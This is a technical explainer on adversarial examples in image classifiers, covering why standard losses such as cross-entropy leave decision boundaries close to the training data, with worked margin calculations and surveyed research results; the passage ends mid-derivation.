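# Why standard loss functions learn accurate but non-robust classifiers

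## Decision boundaries, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "horse" or "the digit 7". Engineers train one by adjusting the numbers in the function, called weights, until it labels a set of training images correctly. They then test it on images kept out of training. Two classifiers can label every training and test image correctly and still differ in how they respond to small changes in the pixels. A change too small for anyone to see may flip the label one classifier gives, while no change of that size flips the label from the other.

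Real networks come close to this. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared two networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbation that a search turns up for each example in place of the example itself. On untouched test images they were level, at 98.59% and 98.56%. When the researchers moved each image a distance of 2 in the worst direction they could find, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 1.77% and the other's to 68.99%. (An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so a distance of 2 is about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly, which is faint rather than invisible.)

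On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial perturbations within a distance of 0.25 cut the standard network's accuracy to 1.91%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 79.93%. Spread evenly across the image, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by little more than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. Adversarial training did lower accuracy on unmodified images here, from 95.25% to 90.83%.

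### Scores, boundaries and margins

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a single score f(x) for each input x is enough. The classifier returns +1 when f(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the output switches, which here is where f(x) = 0. With more classes, Paiton and colleagues define the boundary between any two of them as the set of inputs that get equal scores for both.

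Two easily confused quantities measure how safely a training point x with label y lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The score margin, s = y·f(x), is positive when the classifier labels x correctly and grows as the output favours y more strongly. The input margin is the distance in pixel space from x to the nearest point on the boundary.

Scaling w and b together can raise the score margin of a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, as far as we like without moving the decision boundary. For example, with weights w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the point x = (2, 1) with label +1 has a score margin of 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Its input margin is the score margin divided by the length of the weight vector, 10/5 = 2. Doubling the weights raises the score margin to 20 but leaves the input margin at 20/10 = 2, because the new weights describe the same line.

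Distance here means the size of the perturbation, which can be measured with different norms. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. For a perturbation that adds 0.3 to one pixel and subtracts 0.4 from another, the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4. The choice of norm matters little with two pixels but much more with 784, where changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 2.8.

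Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the distance from a point to a linear classifier's boundary under each norm. The l2 distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the l2 norm of the weights, as above. The l-infinity distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In l-infinity, the point (2, 1) is 10/7, or about 1.43, from the boundary, and lowering both of its coordinates by that much makes the score zero. Neither norm is a perfect model of human perception, as Zhao says, but each defines exactly which changes count.

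An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the classifier labels wrongly, where δ is no larger than some stated size. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the case people usually have in mind with a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation up to a stated size and norm. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted perturbations include leaving the input unchanged. It is much harder to measure. An attack that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists, so figures from attacks, including the ones above, are upper limits on robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof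 that no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label.

### The standard losses

Training minimises the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels, averaged over the training examples. A standard loss is computed only on unperturbed examples. The most natural one is the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes. It is nearly useless for adjusting weights, though, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no predicted label, so the count stays the same. Practitioners therefore minimise a substitute that varies with the score margin s. The last four columns of the table give the value of each loss at four score margins.

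| Loss | Formula | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0-1 | 1 if s ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | log(1 + exp(−s)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | exp(−s) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − s) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − s)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The logistic and exponential losses approach zero as the score margin grows but never reach it, whereas the hinge loss is zero at any score margin of 1 or more. The squared loss is zero only at a score margin of 1 and rises beyond it, so it penalises even correct predictions whose score margin exceeds 1.

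Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy. With many classes, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, this reduces to the logistic formula in the table, where s is the correct class's score minus the other's. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, use the hinge loss. The squared loss is better known for predicting quantities, and for labels of +1 and −1 it equals (f(x) − y)².

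### Gradient descent and a small network

Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step, it computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves all the weights slightly downhill by replacing the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

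Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights θ follow a smooth curve given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Real training uses finite steps, but *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that theorists use gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse.

The network that most of the theory deals with is the two-layer ReLU network:

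f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ)

Each of the k terms is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The output layer then takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Each neuron's output is zero on one side of a flat surface and rises at a constant slope on the other, so the whole function is piecewise linear, and its decision boundary generally consists of flat pieces that meet at angles.

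As with a linear classifier, scaling up every number in the formula except x changes the size of the scores but not which inputs have score zero. Doubling those numbers makes every score four times as large. Vardi calls networks of this kind homogeneous.

### Two early explanations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples by optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that made the network return that label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label.

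"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports adversarial examples for every network it studied. One small MNIST network had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.64%, but perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on its training images to 0%. Random noise did far less damage, leaving about half of the digits correctly classified even at a standard deviation of 1, which made them almost unreadable.

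Random noise rarely produces an adversarial example, but a directed search always does. One proposed explanation is that adversarial examples occupy small "pockets" of very low probability, scattered densely through the input space much as the rational numbers are among the reals. A deep network is a highly nonlinear function of its input, and such a function could well have pockets like these.

Some of Szegedy and colleagues' own results fit the idea poorly. Fooling a purely linear classifier took an average distortion of 0.062, hardly more than fooling the deep network. The adversarial examples also carried over between networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations made for one network, when enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, gave the other an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. It is hard to see why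 two separately trained networks would have accidental pockets in the same places.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Suppose that each of n inputs may change by at most ε. The most damaging perturbation of a linear score moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn if the average absolute weight is m. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the score moves by 0.05 when there are 10 inputs and by more than 15 when there are 3,072, the number in a CIFAR-10 image. No single pixel changes noticeably, but the small effects add up because they all move the score in the same direction.

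Modern networks consist largely of linear parts, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected the same attack to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves that pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. On an ImageNet photograph, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

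They also tracked the scores as ε grew and found wrong answers over long unbroken ranges of ε. Later measurements by Paiton and colleagues also indicate that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for successive adversarial directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the ordinarily trained network, a step of 0.5 in any of the first ten directions was enough to change the label of every image.

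Linearity explains why small changes can add up, but it does not determine how close the boundary is to the data. The clean score w·x is also a sum over n inputs, so it too can grow with n. The distance to the boundary is the input margin, which is the ratio of the score to the size of the weights, and it can differ greatly between two linear classifiers that separate the same images. A flat boundary can also be robust. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images.

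### Training selects the boundary

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that resists adversarial perturbations, but that ordinary supervised training does not require the learned function to have this property. On this view, an explanation should focus on how training selects one function from the many the network can represent.

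In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) accepted that certain strongly nonlinear support vector machines withstand attacks better than neural networks do. But the two kinds of classifier also differ in how they are trained. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the choice of optimisation algorithm does not affect the resulting classifier. Training a neural network is nonconvex, and the algorithm's path helps determine where the decision boundary ends up. Nar and colleagues thought it odd that the boundary should end up extremely close to the points used to place it, and they suspected that the combination of cross-entropy and gradient descent was the cause.

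To test this, they trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss computed on pairs of images from opposite classes. Both networks reached zero training error, with test accuracies of 93.65% and 94.65% respectively. Small perturbations fooled the cross-entropy network even on its training images, while the same attack needed much larger perturbations to fool the other network. The experiment covers only one two-class task, and attacks cannot prove robustness. Still, both runs used the same images and type of network, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the data or the architecture.

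*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses a toy dataset that leaves the decision boundary undetermined across a square in the middle of the input space, so the boundary a network learns there depends on something other than the data. Standard training produced a longer and more complicated boundary than adversarial training did.

A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions with zero training error rather than others. Researchers mostly study it to understand why networks do well on new data. Vardi suggests that it may also explain why networks are not robust, but says it is still unclear why gradient methods tend to learn non-robust networks even in cases where robust ones exist.

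## Whether a boundary that is both accurate and robust exists

If every accurate boundary had to pass close to the data, no change of loss could move the boundary away without making it less accurate, and it would make little sense to blame the loss for adversarial examples. So we first need to check whether an accurate boundary can stay far from the data.

"Exists" can mean four things. It can mean that there is a robust boundary for the training images, or that there is one for the whole distribution, which covers every image the task could produce, weighted by how often it occurs. It can also mean that a particular network can express such a boundary with some setting of its weights, or that a training algorithm can find it from the available images. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and a result that refutes one often does not refute the others.

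### Distances between classes

A crude classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest training image is both accurate and robust on the training images. Its robustness depends on the distance D between the closest two training images with different labels. A training image that moves by less than D/2 stays closer to its starting point than to any image with a different label, so its label does not change. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives this guarantee. No accurate boundary can guarantee more than D/2 for both images of the closest pair, because it has to cross the line between them.

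Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured D for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine classes). They used the l-infinity norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column of the table is D/2, the input margin that the nearest-image classifier guarantees on the training images.

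| Dataset | Usual perturbation size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes (D) | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | D/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

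D/2 exceeds the usual perturbation size in every row, by a factor of 1.5 on SVHN and more than 3 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues left out a few bad images. They dropped three of SVHN's 73,257 training images because one image appears twice under different labels and another is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has three such duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

They also proved a version for whole distributions, assuming that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and returns the class with the smallest distance. An image of a horse is at distance 0 from the horses and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from the horses and more than r from the other classes. The classifier therefore makes no mistakes on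 clean images or under perturbations smaller than r.

The proof depends on the distance between classes in the distribution, though, and Yang and colleagues could only measure it in finite samples. Some unseen dog may look almost exactly like some unseen cat. As a partial check, no CIFAR-10 test image comes within 0.22 of a training image from another class, which is seven times the usual perturbation size, so very close pairs must be rare if they exist. I consider the first claim settled for these datasets in the l-infinity norm, and the second likely.

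### Wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found labelling mistakes in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and proved that fitting such labels perfectly can force a classifier to be non-robust.

Suppose the images of a task fall into small balls of radius ρ, each containing images of only one class, and a small share of the training labels are flipped at random. With enough training images, every ball will contain at least one wrong label. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so a classifier that reproduces all the training labels makes an error within 2ρ of every image. With 100 equally likely balls and 1% of labels wrong, the theorem's formula gives about 76,000 training images for every ball to contain a wrong label with 95% probability. Clean accuracy need not suffer, because the classifier could be right everywhere except at the mislabelled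 points.

This theorem applies to any loss that drives the training error to zero. But it only matters for perturbations as large as the balls, and the distances in the table suggest that the usual perturbations are smaller than that. Those distances include mislabelled training images, so no CIFAR-10 test image lies within 0.22 of any training image with a different label, even if that label is wrong. A classifier could therefore give each mislabelled image a small region of its own and still be robust at 0.031 around every test image.

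Trained networks are more vulnerable to adversarial examples than the theorem requires. In Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST experiments, networks that fitted all their training labels became more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels rose. But the researchers note that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised mistakes alone would make them, and removing the wrong labels did not make networks robust. Adversarially trained networks left some of the mislabelled images unfitted and also failed to fit some unusual, correctly labelled ones, which may partly explain their lower clean accuracy.

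### Limits that hold for every classifier

Two papers from 2018 proved that for certain distributions no classifier can be robust. Both proofs rely on a counterintuitive property of high-dimensional space. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, about 55% of the surface is in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,000 dimensions, the figure is at least 99.6%. If images were spread evenly over such a sphere, and a classifier assigned at most half of it to some class, almost every image in that class would be close to one with a different label.

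Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this argument from the sphere to the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. The classifier either gets it wrong or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε of it, with probability at least

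1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. If every pixel is independent noise, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is above 99.9%.

In real images such as photographs and scanned digits, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated rather than independent, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. At ε = 0.5, the formula drops below zero, and so gives no guarantee, once U passes about 15. Shafahi and colleagues point out that such concentrated classes can be relatively safe. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes the same restriction in related results, which assume that each part of the space has a non-negligible share of the uniform distribution.

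Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether high dimension makes classifiers less robust. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b² but adds no information. If a classifier for the original images is robust to l2 perturbations of size ε, averaging each block and then applying that classifier gives a classifier for the enlarged images that is robust up to size bε. The best achievable robustness therefore grows in proportion to b. Adversarially trained networks matched this scaling, since doubling the width and height of the images doubled the perturbation needed to fool them. Ordinarily trained networks, however, became easier to fool as the images grew. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the training process, because a robust classifier for the larger images existed.

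CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56, yet CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that part of the difference is due to a real limit on robustness, caused by the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class. They call the question in their paper's title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the size of perturbation allowed.

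*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function, the generator, produces images from a list of d random Gaussian numbers, and that moving the list by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. Then, for any classifier whose classes each cover at most half of the images, perturbations of size 2L can change the label of more than 80% of images. The typical size of an image, after rescaling, is about √d, so with d = 100 and L = 1 these perturbations are a fifth of the size of the image, which is clearly perceptible. The limit becomes severe only when d is much larger or the generator is very smooth.

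Fawzi and colleagues then estimated the limit for real datasets by fitting a generator with d = 100. On CIFAR-10, whatever the classifier, at least a quarter of the images change label under perturbations of 10% of the typical image size or less. For an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet, a quarter of the images changed label at 0.02% or less, 500 times below the limit, and adversarial training raised this to 0.2%. On SVHN the limit was 36%, and the best of three ordinary networks reached 1.4%. An upper limit does not prove that any classifier reaches it, and they think theirs is loose, but it is far too high to explain why these networks are so fragile.

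*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres. A third sphere between them separates the classes perfectly and leaves a margin on both sides, so a boundary that is both accurate and robust exists. Trained models classified most random points correctly, but most of those points were close to a misclassified one. In high dimensions, even a small region of errors can be near most of the sphere, so a nearly perfect boundary may still not be robust.

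For some distributions, no boundary is both accurate and robust. The best-known example is a model by Tsipras and colleagues in which the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues argue that this model does not describe image datasets, whose classes are much farther apart than the usual perturbation sizes.

### What a network can express

A classifier that stores images and measures distances is not a neural network, so the third claim needs its own evidence. Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with a robust training method and gave it access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on clean images and 99.99% under attack at a perturbation size of 0.031. The MNIST and SVHN networks also stayed at or above 99.9% under attack. Within the limits of what the attack can detect, these results show that an ordinary architecture has weights that keep the boundary away from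 the images in these datasets. They are not evidence about new images.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) proved robustness instead of testing it with an attack. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that the output never moves by a larger l2 distance than the input. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε, no perturbation of size ε can change the predicted label. The share of clean images that meet this condition is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, which they call certified robust accuracy.

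One of these networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with certified robustness to perturbations of size 1, whereas Paiton and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had lost nearly all its accuracy on test images at size 0.25. The result also tells us about l2 distances between classes, which the table's l-infinity distances do not. If nearly all training images are at least 1 from the boundary in the l2 norm, nearly all pairs from different classes are at least 2 apart. The same networks did much worse on test images.

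Paiton and colleagues tested how much the architecture affects the boundary. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training. For each image, they measured the distance to the boundary along the 50 perpendicular adversarial directions described earlier and along random directions between them. The two ordinarily trained networks had similar distances, even though the architectures differ in test accuracy. Changing the training method affected the distances much more than changing the architecture did.

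A step of 0.5 fooled the ordinary network every time, but the adversarially trained network kept 65.4% accuracy in the worst direction, 84.5% in the second and 87.2% from the fourth onwards. The ordinary network's boundary also stayed close in the directions in between, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly as the researchers added dimensions. They also measured curvature near 50 of the images and found that the ordinary network's boundary bowed away from the image on average, which fits poorly with the idea that adversarial examples come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

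So the architecture does not force the boundary to be as close as ordinary training puts it. We cannot determine from the study how far away it could be. The adversarially trained network's accuracy still fell to 36.3% with a step of 1 in the worst direction, and to 2.7% with a step of 2. Each CIFAR-10 network was also trained only once, although five runs on MNIST differed less from one another than the images did. For certain synthetic datasets, theorists have written down explicit weights for a robust two-layer ReLU network.

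For some tasks, a robust classifier exists but simple models cannot represent it. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) gives an example with n inputs, each of which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier that takes the sign of the inputs' sum is almost always right when n is large. With 100,000 inputs, the sum is typically about 2,000 in the right direction, give or take 300. But an adversary who can change each input by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. A linear classifier that uses only one input withstands this attack, since a change of 0.5 cannot flip the sign of a 1, but it is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier for this task has a substantial error rate under this attack.

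Rounding each input to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the perturbation completely. A linear classifier cannot round, but a ReLU network can, using two neurons per input, so a neural network can represent a boundary that is both accurate and robust in this example.

In Nakkiran's second example, each input consists of n random bits and one extra number, and the label is a function g of the bits. The extra number is ε when the label is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so a classifier can get every label right by reading that number alone. A perturbation of size ε can erase the difference between the two values, and the classifier then has to compute g from the bits. If g is irregular enough, that takes exponentially long. Nakkiran admits that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but suggests that g might instead be just too hard for networks of a certain size.

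It is unclear whether something similar holds for photographs. The robust fits to CIFAR-10 show that current networks have enough capacity to fit the training images robustly. Prach and Lampert warn that this does not extend to the full distribution, which might need larger networks.

### Learning the boundary from the data available

The fourth claim has the weakest support. When Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it reached about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Its boundary was robust around most of the training images, but that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Other robust training methods had similar gaps.

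Prach and Lampert proved that this can happen to any learning algorithm, using data much like Nakkiran's second example. The first d − 1 inputs are each randomly +1 or −1, so together they pick out one corner of a cube. An arbitrary rule gives each corner a label. The last input is a tiny number whose sign matches the label. A classifier that uses only the last input is linear, easy to learn and 100% accurate. A classifier that applies the rule for the corners has 100% robust accuracy. But when an attack sets the last input to zero, a learned classifier can do no better than chance on corners that were not in its training data.

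They choose d so that n training examples cover at most one corner in 64, which keeps any algorithm's average robust accuracy below 51%. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 inputs are enough. Each further input doubles the number of corners, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also prove a matching upper limit, which is that if a robust classifier exists, the nearest-image method can find one with exponentially many examples.

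The exponential figure depends on allowing any labelling of the corners, including labellings with no pattern. Photographs presumably have far more pattern than that. Nakkiran cites work by Bubeck and colleagues which found that, under reasonable assumptions, a number of examples polynomial in the dimension is often sufficient in principle, although the computation may still be infeasible.

Experiments suggest that a milder version of the problem affects real images. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation fixed. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy for l2 perturbations of about 0.14. Extra computation alone helped much less. In a separate test, a single architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss. At 5 points per doubling, going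 from 61.7% to 90% would take about fifty times as many images, and more if the gains shrink.

CIFAR-10 also has something like the tiny last input. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in image space from most to least variation in the data, then removed directions 17 to 512. An ordinary network trained on the altered images still reached 86% test accuracy, but robust training reached only 35%. The remaining directions with large variation were too uninformative to generalise from, and the informative ones varied so little that a small perturbation could overwrite them.

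Ordinary training produces networks that are fragile on their training images as well as on new ones. A shortage of data can explain why a network that is robust on its training images is fragile on new ones, but it does not explain fragility on the training images themselves. Yang and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of its training images correctly, but 0% of them under attack at 0.031. The nearest-image classifier has an input margin of at least 0.106 on every one of those images, and the same architecture classified about 93% of them correctly under attack after adversarial training. Neither the data nor the architecture therefore prevented a much more robust boundary on the training images.

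## What a standard loss measures and what it leaves undecided

A standard loss is an average with one term per training example. With two classes it has the form

L = (1/n)·[ℓ(s₁) + ℓ(s₂) + … + ℓ(sₙ)]

where sᵢ = yᵢ·f(xᵢ) is the score margin of training point i, and ℓ is the logistic, hinge or squared formula from the earlier table. The classifier affects L only through its scores at the n training points. The decision boundary lies elsewhere, at the inputs where the score is zero, and nothing in L depends on how far away those inputs are.

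Two classifiers can have the same loss and very different input margins. Suppose each input is a single number x, and there are two training points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The classifier f(x) = x changes sign at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. The classifier g(x) = −1 + 100·max(0, x − 0.98), a ReLU neuron plus a constant, stays at −1 until x = 0.98, then rises steeply to 1 at x = 1. It changes sign at x = 0.99, only 0.01 from the positive point. Both classifiers output 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, so their losses are equal under every standard loss function.

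Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, show something similar with a trained network. They trained a four-layer network on points in a plane, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss that penalises small estimated input margins. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy, but their decision boundaries were visibly different. They also give a practical reason for leaving distance out of the loss, which is that computing an exact input margin is intractable for deep networks, whereas a score margin takes one run of the network.

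### Scaling sends the logistic loss to zero

The tie in the example with f and g occurs at one particular setting of the weights. The logistic loss produces a much more general tie, among all the boundaries that separate the training data.

If a classifier labels every training point correctly, the smallest of its score margins sᵢ, called m, is positive. Multiplying all its scores by a positive constant c changes no labels, so the boundary stays where it was, but each point's loss becomes log(1 + exp(−c·sᵢ)). Since log(1 + z) is never more than z when z is positive, the average loss is at most exp(−c·m), which goes to zero as c grows. Scaling can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any boundary that classifies the training data perfectly, but the loss never reaches zero because every term is positive at any finite c. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018)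 proves this for linear classifiers.

The same thing happens with more than two classes. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that if a classifier has perfect training accuracy, multiplying all its scores by any c > 1 strictly lowers its training cross-entropy, because scaling widens the gap between the correct class's score and every other score.

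Scaling up the scores can lower the loss indefinitely only if the classifier gets every training point right. If one point has a score margin of −1, multiplying the scores by c makes its loss roughly c, so too much scaling raises the average loss, and some finite scale is best. Neural networks often do fit all their training data, and they can then keep lowering the loss just by enlarging the weights of the last layer.

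Once a network fits its training data, further training can consist largely of scaling up its scores. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 113 and compared each weight update with the direction that only scales up the scores. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates became strongly aligned with that direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean identical directions). These tasks are unusually easy to memorise, so the figure may not hold for networks trained on photographs.

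*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that driving the loss to zero makes the function arbitrarily steep somewhere between two training points with different labels, because their scores move apart without limit while the distance between the points stays fixed. In the paper's MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights (the most that the weight matrices can stretch an input) grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

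Cross-entropy can make a network steep, but steepness alone doesn't make it fragile, as Béthune and colleagues point out. Dividing all of a network's scores by its greatest steepness gives a much gentler function with the same boundary, accuracy and adversarial examples. Steepness matters only relative to the scores, which is the subject of the conversion below.

The other standard losses also do not determine where the boundary goes. Any perfect boundary reaches a hinge loss of exactly zero if the scores are scaled up enough. Scaling up often does not lower the squared loss, because larger scores can overshoot their target, as Prieto and colleagues note. But a flexible enough network can still output exactly +1 and −1 at the training points and cross zero anywhere between them, as f and g do.

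On a computer, even the logistic loss reaches zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that standard implementations with 32-bit numbers round the loss to exactly 0 once the score margin passes about 16.6. In bf16, a 16-bit format, this happens at about 5.5. If every training point is past the threshold, the computed loss is 0 wherever the boundary is.

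### A lower loss for a closer boundary

Before that point, the loss does differ between boundaries, but it can be lower for a boundary that is closer to the training points. Take two training points in the plane, (2, 0.1) with label +1 and (−2, −0.1) with label −1, and classifiers of the form f(x) = w·x. The weights (1, 0) give a vertical boundary, which is almost as far from the points as any boundary can be. The weights (0, 100) give a horizontal boundary that passes very close to both. By symmetry, the two points have the same score margin and loss for any w.

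| Weights | Size of weights (l2 norm) | Score margin | Input margin | Logistic loss per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.127 |
| (0, 100) | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.000045 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 200 | 2 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

In the first two rows, the classifier whose boundary is 20 times closer to the data has a loss about 2,800 times lower, so choosing between the two by loss would favor the less robust one.

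The other rows show that this is entirely due to the size of the weights. When both classifiers have weights of size 1, or both have size 100, the vertical boundary has the lower loss. A linear classifier's score margin is the size of its weights multiplied by the input margin, so with weights of size R, a point at distance d from the boundary has loss log(1 + exp(−R·d)). For a fixed R, this loss falls as d increases. A boundary closer to the points therefore needs larger weights to reach the same loss. For a loss of 0.000045, the vertical boundary needs weights of size 5 and the horizontal one needs weights of size 100.

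With more points, fixing the size of the weights doesn't guarantee that the boundary with the larger worst-case margin has the lower loss, because the loss is an average and many distant points can outweigh one close point. Suppose nine points sit at (1, 2) and one at (1, 0.1), all with label +1, and their mirror images through the origin have label −1. The vertical boundary is at distance 1 from every point. The horizontal boundary is at distance 2 from nine-tenths of the points and 0.1 from the rest. With weights of size 1, the average loss is 0.313 for the vertical boundary and 0.179 for the horizontal one, even though the horizontal boundary has the smaller worst-case margin. With weights of size 10, the losses are 0.000045 and 0.031, so the order reverses. The distant points now contribute almost nothing, and the difference in loss comes mainly from the closest points.

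This is why the size of the weights matters in the theory. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues about linear classifiers trained with a penalty on the size of the weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best boundary approaches the one with the largest possible input margin. Without a penalty, the logistic loss has no minimum, and the boundary depends on the direction in which gradient descent enlarges the weights.

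### Converting score margins into input margins

A neural network has no single weight vector to divide the score margin by. The closest equivalent is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, ∇f(x), which gives how fast the score changes as each pixel changes.

Near x, the score is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ after a perturbation δ. In the l2 norm, the quickest way to bring a positive score down is to move directly against the gradient, which lowers the score by the gradient's length for each unit of distance. The score therefore reaches zero after a distance of roughly

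input margin ≈ score margin / (size of the gradient)

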